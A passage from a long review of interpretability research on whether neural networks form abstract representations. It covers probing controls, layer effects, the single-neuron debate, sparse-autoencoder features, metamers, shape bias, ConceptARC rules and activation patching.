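The probe with 1,000 hidden units is hardly better than the linear one on the real tags, but it can memorize most of the random ones. Its high score is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy and made the probe much more selective.

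The control task can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is often enough to predict its part of speech because many words have one usual part of speech. If so, accuracy alone would favour the layer that represents individual words more clearly.

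*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so pure memorization is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids the need to tune a probe for selectivity. It measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels using the probe, and the total includes the probe's own complexity. A probe that memorizes thousands of words therefore needs many bits, even if it makes no mistakes.

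Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they had picked up more than position.

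*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That is reasonable, but a representation can encode a property without being abstract. A linear probe on raw MNIST pixels would probably also be selective, because it could learn the digits but would struggle to memorize random labels for thousands of images. Evidence of abstraction still requires a comparison with the raw input and a test in contexts missing from the probe's training.

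Neither control shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that detecting information in a representation does not explain how the model uses it to produce an output. For example, probes could detect the people in the photographs that Fedzechkina and colleagues used, although no question was about those people.

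Later layers may also use a direction in a more complicated way than a linear probe can show. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one direction that made a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If the direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should have strengthened the same effect. Hewitt allows that some directions may behave linearly, and he found this one with an optimization procedure, so such cases may be rare in ordinary use. But these cases occur in common language models, and a probe would not reveal them.

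### The best layer is often in the middle

The last layer of a language model has to predict the next token, and other properties are often easier to read from earlier layers. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the layers of several language models on 32 tasks that involved classifying, grouping or ranking texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. The models included ordinary transformers, BERT, which reads text in both directions, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

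Picking the best of many intermediate layers gives some advantage over the last layer by chance, so a 2-point difference may mean little. Chance is unlikely to explain a 16-point difference, or why the best layers are near the middle in such different models. The contrast with ResNet-50 fits Doimo's comparison of a classifier with Image GPT, where distance from the output also seemed to matter.

Skean and colleagues explain the result as a balance between keeping information and discarding noise. They measure how widely a set of representations spreads by

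S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. S is 0 if all the representations lie along one direction and largest if they use every direction equally. In models that read from left to right, the tokens within a passage spread over fewer directions in the middle layers. In BERT, the change was much milder.

This seems to conflict with the high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues found, but they compared tokens from different passages, taking one from each. The tokens within a passage can become more alike while the passages remain far apart. For example, the representation of every word in a film review might come to encode that the review is hostile. This would help a classifier even if the model discarded nothing, so the task scores don't show that the loss of noise is responsible.

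### Representations shared between languages

Translation is a good test of generality because a sentence and its translation may share no words. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that language models process different languages and different kinds of data in a shared space, where inputs with similar meanings are close together. It finds that equivalent sentences in different languages have similar representations in the intermediate layers.

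The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which tokens get the highest scores. In models trained mainly on English, these are often English words even when the text is in another language. Models that process images and sound behaved similarly. When researchers shifted the middle layers' activations in a direction derived from English while a model processed text in another language, the output changed in the corresponding way.

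The logit lens can't distinguish a concept shared across languages from an English one. It can only return tokens, so a concept that belongs to no language would still appear as some word. In a model trained mostly on English, that word would probably be English. English words in the lens's output therefore don't establish that the model translates everything into English.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study of multilingual models in which the correlation between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then declined. The review suggests that the first and last layers deal with particular languages and the middle ones with concepts.

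Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) tested more directly whether a model shares computation across languages. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They described its computation using features, the units of a second network trained to imitate the model's layers. Some features were specific to one language, but features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the word for "cold".

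These interventions are stronger evidence of generality than any probe's accuracy, because the same change had the same meaning in three contexts. They also separate the relation, the thing it applies to and the language, much as the flat layout of squares and circles separates shape and colour. The main limitation is the small set of prompts.

### The 2026 argument about single neurons

The features in Anthropic's study came from a second network because most researchers had given up on interpreting a language model's individual neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) explained that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues had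 produced in their toy networks.

Nick Cammarata, who helped publish the early examples, now rejects this explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron, counted separately. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

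Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would probably call the neuron polysemantic. The example also shows that a neuron can become more general even when its inputs share no surface feature, contrary to Locke's account.

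Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for more specific kinds. This is the best evidence so far that a shortage of units can make a network form broader concepts. By contrast, the toy network packed five specific features into two units. The results may differ because the layers are of different kinds. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in its neurons. Even in Cammarata's networks, the limited number of units would explain only how broad the concepts are. The photographs and the training task presumably explain why they are concepts of cars.

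Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Including weaker activations adds related topics, so a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to other voyages and steam engines. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings.

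Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata also co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in these experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one causally dominant role, though some were polysemantic. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is much easier to rule out than text on a closely related topic.

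inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by a group posting under that name, repeated the first test on 23 open models. With the same limit on the rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This does not contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, which the group has yet to test. It does mean that a description of how a large model processes a single word would have to mention a great many jobs.

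A concept can also involve many neurons even when each has a clear role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that it takes about 100 neurons to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. These are a small fraction of the model's neurons, but none of them alone represents agreement in general.

### What a neuron adds to the output

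In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November 2026 study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They interpreted this vector with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe in *Circuits Updates* (2026) as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens averages, over many tokens, how a small change at one layer affects what comes later.

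Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output has a single meaning. It captures only the name that the evangelist and the program share. A neuron with one consistent function can therefore generalize across uses of a word without generalizing about the things the word refers to.

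In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text. They report that the neurons they chose generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A broad concept such as harmfulness seems to be spread over more neurons than they chose.

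### Features that split and features with holes

The main alternative to studying neurons is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce the activations of one layer. Its middle layer is usually much wider than the original layer, so it has no bottleneck. The loss instead penalizes the middle layer's activations, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Researchers call each unit in the middle layer a feature and the full set a dictionary.

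The size of the dictionary affects how general its features are. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one feature for Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary for the same layer had three, which responded to different kinds of Base64 text. In a later study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found that one feature for San Francisco became two in a larger dictionary and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. The language model was the same each time, so the difference came only from the choice of dictionary.

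A general feature can also fail to activate in some cases it should cover because a narrower feature represents them instead, which is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption*, a 2024 paper by David Chanin and colleagues, describes a feature that was active for words starting with S but not for "short", because a feature specific to "short" also represented its first letter.

This happens because of the penalty on activations. Suppose a layer represents every dog by adding a vector d, and adds a second vector r if the dog is a retriever. Both vectors have length 1, and they are at right angles. A dictionary with one feature for d and one for r needs two activations of 1 to reproduce a retriever, so the penalty is proportional to 2. If we replace r with a feature of length 1 that points along d + r, that feature can reproduce a retriever alone, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.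 The penalty for other dogs does not change. The second dictionary therefore has a lower penalty and reproduces everything equally well, but its "dog" feature does not activate for retrievers.

The network still represents d for every dog, and a linear probe could read it without exception. The exception for retrievers appears only in the researchers' description of the layer. A monitor that relied on the "dog" feature would still miss every retriever, and someone who studied only the dictionary might wrongly conclude that the network had not formed the general concept.

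### One level of generality or many

Feature splitting suggests that a layer has no single natural level of generality, since dictionaries of different sizes contain features at different levels. However, this is partly because the method rewards different descriptions at different dictionary sizes. Cammarata's result does not have this problem, because the size of the network itself determined whether its neurons responded to cars in general or to specific kinds.

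Researchers have also looked for levels of abstraction that correspond to depth. Ilin, Watson and Kozma (2017), in *Abstraction hierarchy in deep learning neural networks*, measured how strongly the activations in different layers of an image classifier were correlated within each category. Their measure of abstraction mostly increased in small steps from layer to layer, with a few larger jumps that they thought might mark a change of level. *Network Dissection* found a broad progression from colours in earlier layers to objects in later ones, but also units in similar networks that varied widely in generality, including one that responded to both horses and dogs.

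A single layer can represent several levels of generality at once. In the example with dogs, the representation of a retriever includes both d, the general concept, and r, the specific one. A later unit that puts weight only on d responds the same way to all dogs, while one that also puts weight on r responds differently to retrievers. How general the representation is in practice depends on which of these units produces the answer.

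## Whether networks ignore the same details as people

A person who has the concept of a dog counts a retriever and a dachshund as the same kind of thing, despite their differences. A unit that is active for both seems to ignore the same differences, but it might also be active for things that nobody would call a dog. Ordinary photographs rarely include the things that would reveal this, so researchers have to construct examples to find out what a network treats as equivalent.

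### Images that match only inside the network

In research on colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded one layer's activations for a natural image, such as a photograph of an elephant. They then took an image of random noise and used an algorithm to change its pixels over 24,000 steps, bringing that layer's activations closer to the recorded ones. This is like training, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed. Once the layer matches closely, all later layers and the network's answer match too, though earlier layers can still differ.

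Some metamers, which are different images that produce nearly the same response in a network, must exist. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories has only 1,000 outputs. For any picture, there are therefore at least 149,528 independent directions in which a tiny change has almost no effect on the outputs. People also treat vast numbers of different pictures alike. If a network ignored the same things as people, such as pose and lighting, a metamer of an elephant picture should still look like an elephant to people.

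Feather and colleagues showed people natural images and metamers for 0.3 seconds each and asked them to choose among 16 categories. People recognized nearly 90 percent of the natural images. They also recognized most metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance (about 6 percent) at the last layers. This pattern held for all ten standard image networks, and many of the metamers from late layers looked like noise. Two networks trained to recognize spoken words gave similar results, and their metamers from late layers sounded like noise.

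Metamers from early layers closely resemble the original image because those layers ignore very little. A layer that merely copied the pixels would pass the test perfectly, so success at the early layers doesn't mean that they ignore the same details as people. Deeper layers tolerate more variation, consistent with the textbook claim, but much of that variation matters to people. The network could still be injective, since the activations match closely but not exactly.

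Training on labels does not explain the mismatch with people, because networks trained without labels had similar metamers. The task does not seem to require this kind of invariance either, because other networks usually failed to recognize metamers from a model's late layers. When other networks did recognize a model's metamers, people tended to recognize them too. Much of what a late layer ignores is therefore specific to its network. This counts against a strong form of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, although networks may still agree about ordinary photographs.

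Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images containing small changes that an algorithm has chosen to fool it. Metamers from networks trained this way were easier for people and other networks to recognize, though still harder than natural images. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) extended the test to vision transformers and found that matching several networks at once generally made metamers more recognizable. Metamers matched to groups of transformers, however, looked neither natural nor recognizable.

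People might also have peculiar invariances of their own. Nobody can check this with the same method, because it would require access to a person's neural activity at every stage. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training reduces such invariances in networks, so a recognition system need not have them. The reply is fair, but it does not show that people are free of them.

They also suggest that brains may keep pose and similar details, but represent them in separate directions from the object's identity. A metamer would then have to match the original's pose as well as its category, and would probably be recognizable. Training networks on many tasks might encourage this format, which fits what Johnston and Fusi found.

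### Shape and texture

If convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into objects, they should rely heavily on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people named the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17 to 43 percent for three other networks.

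Texture was often enough for the task these networks had learned. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels still included the right answer in its top five guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81 percent of the time. The same architecture could therefore learn either strategy, depending on its training data. Reliance on texture does not explain the metamers, though, because Feather and colleagues found that networks trained on repainted pictures had equally unrecognizable metamers.

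Later researchers found problems with the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that masking the background texture raised networks' shape scores without any change to the networks.

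The score is also only a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that identifies 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 percent of shapes and 20 percent of textures. When they let convolutional networks choose from all their categories, the networks named the shape in only 4 percent of the pictures and the texture in 21 percent.

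Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. Cutting a picture into 36 squares and shuffling them destroys most of the shape but leaves the texture. A smoothing filter removes fine texture and keeps the outlines. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Squares shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% |
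| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 76% | 95% |

Among the networks tested, CLIP came closest to people. The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when images kept their texture but had their shapes broken up, which is hard to explain if it relied simply on texture. It kept 83 percent when the picture was in only nine pieces, so it seems to have relied on small shapes rather than whole outlines.

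*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that training with language moves them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues did not test the largest current models that handle both images and text, so their results don't establish how those models process images. CLIP and people could also lose similar amounts of accuracy while using different features.

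### Human categories and model clusters

With words, researchers can compare whole systems of categories. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, including Rosch's. They took the vectors for these words from more than 40 models and sorted them with k-means, a standard method for finding compact clusters. They measured how well the clusters matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

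The average was about 0.55 at each model's best layer, so the models clearly distinguish something like "bird" from something like "furniture". A version of BERT with 340 million weights reached 0.60, as good as or better than models 100 times larger.

The models matched people much less closely on which members of a category are typical. Shani and colleagues checked whether the vectors for typical birds, such as "robin", were closer in direction to the vector for "bird" than the vectors for less typical birds were. For most models, the rank correlation between this closeness and human ratings of typicality was below 0.2. This may understate what the models represent. A model could encode typicality along one direction among thousands, which a probe could detect even though it would barely affect the angle between two word vectors.

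The main claim of the paper is that models compress more aggressively than people. It scores a set of categories by

L = I(X;C) + βD

where X is the item, C is its category, and D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its category. Lower scores are better. With β = 1, the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are more useful for flexible thinking.

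This comparison favours the models because k-means chooses clusters to make D small. Suppose four words have the values 0, 1, 10 and 11 in a model with one dimension. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, so D is 0.25. If people group 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, D is 25. Both groupings have the same I(X;C), so the model's clusters score much better. But people supplied only the categories, and the distances came from the model. The human grouping might be very compact if the distances came from people's minds instead.

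The result therefore shows that human categories are not the most compact way to group a model's vectors, which is a weaker claim than saying that people compress less than models do. There is also no evidence that a better score makes a model more capable. Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between the score and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Two phases and the brain

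Brain recordings let researchers compare networks with people without relying on how people name or sort things. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used scans of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. They gave the same words to language models and fitted weighted sums of each layer's activations to predict activity at each point in the brain.

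Cheng and Antonello found that intermediate layers predicted brain activity best. In one model, OPT-1.3B, the best was layer 17, where the model's information about the next token began to improve sharply. The change was more gradual in Pythia, the other model family they tested. They propose that a language model first builds an abstract description of the text and then uses it to predict the next token.

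*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* tested this proposal with more models and with electrode recordings from nine other people. In every language model, the last layer was best at predicting the next token, but the layer that best predicted brain activity lay 40 to 70 percent of the way through. Skill at predicting words therefore doesn't explain how well a layer predicts brain activity. High dimension alone doesn't explain it either, because random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the models' layers reached a correlation of only about 0.04 with brain activity, compared with more than 0.1 for the best layers.

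The researchers also trained a speech model to predict the brain scans directly. Its intrinsic dimension rose, and probes could extract more information about meaning from it. This is evidence that the link between meaning and brain activity is not just a coincidence of depth, although it comes from one speech model.

All this is good evidence that the middle layers and the brain share information about meaning, but it is little evidence that they ignore the same details. The fitted weights can select the information in a layer that helps predict brain activity and leave out the rest. If a brain region responded only to shape, a layer that held shape, colour and position would predict it perfectly, even though the layer would respond differently to 16 squares and the region would respond the same way to all of them. In vision and hearing, Feather and colleagues found no significant relation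 between how well networks predicted brain activity and how recognizable their metamers were to people.

### Right answers from unintended rules

People and models can also differ even when both answer correctly. In a ConceptARC puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles test simple concepts such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 of these puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. The models received each grid as a table of digits that stood for colours, while people saw pictures.

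OpenAI's o3, with access to programming tools, solved 75.6 percent of the puzzles, and people solved 73 percent. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7 percent for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules people gave with correct answers.

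In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The rule that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave was instead to take the second smallest of the digits that occurred least often. This happened to produce the right answer, even though the digits were arbitrary codes for colours. A model may not have used the rule it gives, but in over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the answer followed from the stated rule.

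Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it produced the correct grid only 29.2 percent of the time but gave the intended rule 40 percent of the time. It evidently found the rule for some puzzles whose grids it got wrong.

These models date from 2025, so the percentages do not describe the latest ones. Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on the later GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". On the original ARC puzzles, which inspired ConceptARC, accuracy fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs to 63 and 67 percent. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so the model probably depended partly on the digits, though unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for it to process.

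In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles and tested several recent open models on 1,600 of them, each with ten test grids. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63 percent chance on every grid, it would get all ten right on only about 1 percent of the puzzles. The best models therefore seem to have found reliable rules for some puzzles and, for many others, rules that worked on only some of the grids.

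Inside the models, puzzles clustered mainly by the operation they required, such as moving, removing or recolouring an object, rather than by the concepts the benchmark's designers had in mind. Puzzles that involved moving objects were often close together even when their rules and scenes were quite different, so this grouping looks like a real abstraction.

### When a different abstraction is a defective one

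A network can form an abstraction even if it ignores different details than people do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that any departure from human strategy shows a lack of generality. If a model learned a method of addition that works for all numbers, it would be odd to say it can't add just because people use a different method.

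People might tell squares from circles by looking for corners. A network could instead divide a shape's area by the square of its perimeter, which gives 0.063 for every square and 0.080 for every circle, whatever the size, colour or position. Another network might measure only the area, because the squares in its training data happened to be larger. All three methods could score perfectly on the training pictures, but the third would fail on a small square. Both networks' methods differ from the human one, but only the third is defective, because it doesn't reliably tell squares from circles.

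The same test applies to most of the evidence about people and networks. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs. That reliance is reasonable, because fields and residential areas differ in texture. But repainting a picture of an elephant doesn't change the elephant's shape, and a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right answer among its top five guesses for only 16.4 percent of repainted pictures. The version trained on repainted pictures did so for 82.6 percent of ordinary photographs it had not seen before. Its features were better for recognizing objects in general, as well as more like those people use.

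The rule about the second smallest digit is flawed too, because changing the colour codes can change its answer without changing the puzzle. Clustering by operation is harder to judge, because grouping puzzles by "move the object" is as legitimate as grouping them by "inside and outside". Only the failures on further grids show that something is missing.

People should be held to the same standard as networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. People failed 27 percent of the ConceptARC puzzles, but this isn't taken to mean that they lack the concept of "inside".

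Metamers are the hardest case, because they would almost never occur outside a laboratory. Still, a network that labels an image resembling noise "elephant" is wrong about what the image shows, and other networks trained for the same task usually don't make the same mistake. The invariance is therefore a defect, though it may rarely affect the network's answers to ordinary photographs.

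## Whether networks use their abstract representations

A network could form a general representation that leaves out the same details people ignore without using it, because later layers might give that representation no weight. To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers change the representation while the network is running and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Copying activations between runs

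The usual method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, illustrate it with a prompt about opposites: "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" A language model that picks up the pattern answers "Dirty". They also use a corrupted version, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", whose examples follow no rule, so the model has little reason to give an opposite. The procedure is:

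1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the output of each attention head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the probability it gives to "Dirty".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one head with the recorded output.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the one in step 3.

If the probability rises from 2 to 12 percent, the head's effect is 0.10. In step 3, Opiełka and colleagues actually insert the head's average output over many clean prompts. This average contains little information about any particular word, so a head with a large effect probably carries information about the task and not just the word "Dirty". Most heads in their models had an effect close to zero.

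A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few heads with the largest effects. Earlier researchers found that adding the function vector for opposites to a model's activations can make the model answer "slow" to the prompt "fast:" with no examples. Many people took this to mean that the vector represents the concept "opposite".

### Vectors that drive answers and vectors that ignore format

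Opiełka and colleagues tested this interpretation with seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories, causes, translations, past tenses and plurals. They presented each relation as word pairs in English, word pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with between 7 and 72 billion weights.

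The function vectors changed with the format. For the same relation, the vector from word pairs was almost at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions. This difference remained when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers alone don't explain it.

The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs don't depend on the format. For each head, they calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and ranked the heads by how well this similarity matched whether the two prompts shared a relation. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. The five best heads for concept vectors did not include any of the five best for function vectors in any of the four models. The two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads. Both kinds of head were in similar layers.

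To compare the effects of the two vectors, the researchers mixed pairs of opposites with English–French translations in one prompt. The models tended to continue with a translation. For the word "salty", the larger Llama model assigned a probability of 49 percent to the start of the French translation and 2 percent to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for opposites.

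| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector therefore carried the language or layout of its source into the answer, while the concept vector had much the same effect whatever its source. Across all the relations and models, concept vectors usually had smaller but more consistent effects than function vectors from the matching format. In another test, concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards Spanish opposites when the prompt was in Spanish. It seems that they encode something like "give the opposite" and that the rest of the prompt determines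 the language.

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models do form abstract representations of relations, but that largely different components drive their answers. The separation between the heads is clear, but the function vectors may still contain something abstract. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, and that all the different parts are at right angles to each other. Vectors for two relations in the same format then have a cosine of 0.9, while vectors for one relation in two formats have a cosine of 0.1. The vectors would cluster by format even though each contained a relation part that was the same in every format.

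Some of their results fit this possibility. When they copied activations from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted English word pairs, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. Later layers could evidently use something in that head's output despite the change of format. Copying in the opposite direction had an effect of only 0.02, so whatever the formats share did not help equally in both directions.

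Patching between formats never selected any of the top five concept-vector heads, but the model may still use them. Patching a corrupted prompt tests whether a single head can restore a task that is absent from the prompt, and concept vectors are poor at that. They work when the relation is already present and competes with another one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect a relation that the function heads then carry out, or might belong to a backup mechanism. The steering results don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, and an amplified vector can change an answer even if it has little influence at its normal size.

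### Concepts without a stable vector

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that concept vectors could represent the correct concept even when the model gave the wrong answer. A model can therefore have a suitable abstract representation and still fail to use it to answer correctly.

The study also found no stable vector for "previous" or "next". The best head scored 0.16 for how closely its similarities matched these concepts, compared with 0.75 for relations between words such as opposites. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The larger Llama model was nevertheless 98 percent accurate on familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday", and 62 percent accurate when it had to find the item before or after an asterisk in an arbitrary string.

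The researchers connect the missing vector with poor generalization. On puzzles about the next letter in an alphabet given in the prompt, accuracy was 35 percent for the ordinary alphabet, 10 percent with two letters out of place and zero with ten out of place. A model that had memorized several lists without a general concept of "next" would be expected to show this pattern. However, the method detects only vectors that point in similar directions, so it would miss a rule that works as a rotation around a circle. The model might represent "next" as such a rotation, since days and months come in cycles. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a non-linear representation, and they tested only Llama 3.1 models.

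### Variables in place of words

In the pattern ABA, the letter A works like a variable in algebra and can stand for any word, as long as it stands for the same word both times. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for an equivalent of these variables in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contained two examples of either ABA or ABB, made from random words, and an unfinished third. For instance, after "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", the correct completion of "cup tree" is "cup". The model was right 95 percent of the time, although the words themselves gave no clue to the pattern.

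The researchers propose that three types of attention head produce the answer:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work on the last word of each example. In "cat dog cat", they find the earlier "cat" and copy information about its position instead of its identity. The last word thereby gets a label equivalent to "A".
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, look at the labels of the last words in the two examples and predict that the next label is also "A".
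- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

The patching experiment separates a word's role in the pattern from the word itself. Two example prompts, shortened here to one complete example each, are "cat dog cat, cup tree", which follows ABA, and "dog cat cat, tree cup", which follows ABB. In both, the third word is "cat" and the right answer is "cup". If the activations at the third word represented only the word "cat", copying them from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt would change nothing. If they represent the word's role, the model should now complete "cup tree" according to ABB and answer "tree", which is the right answer to neither original prompt.

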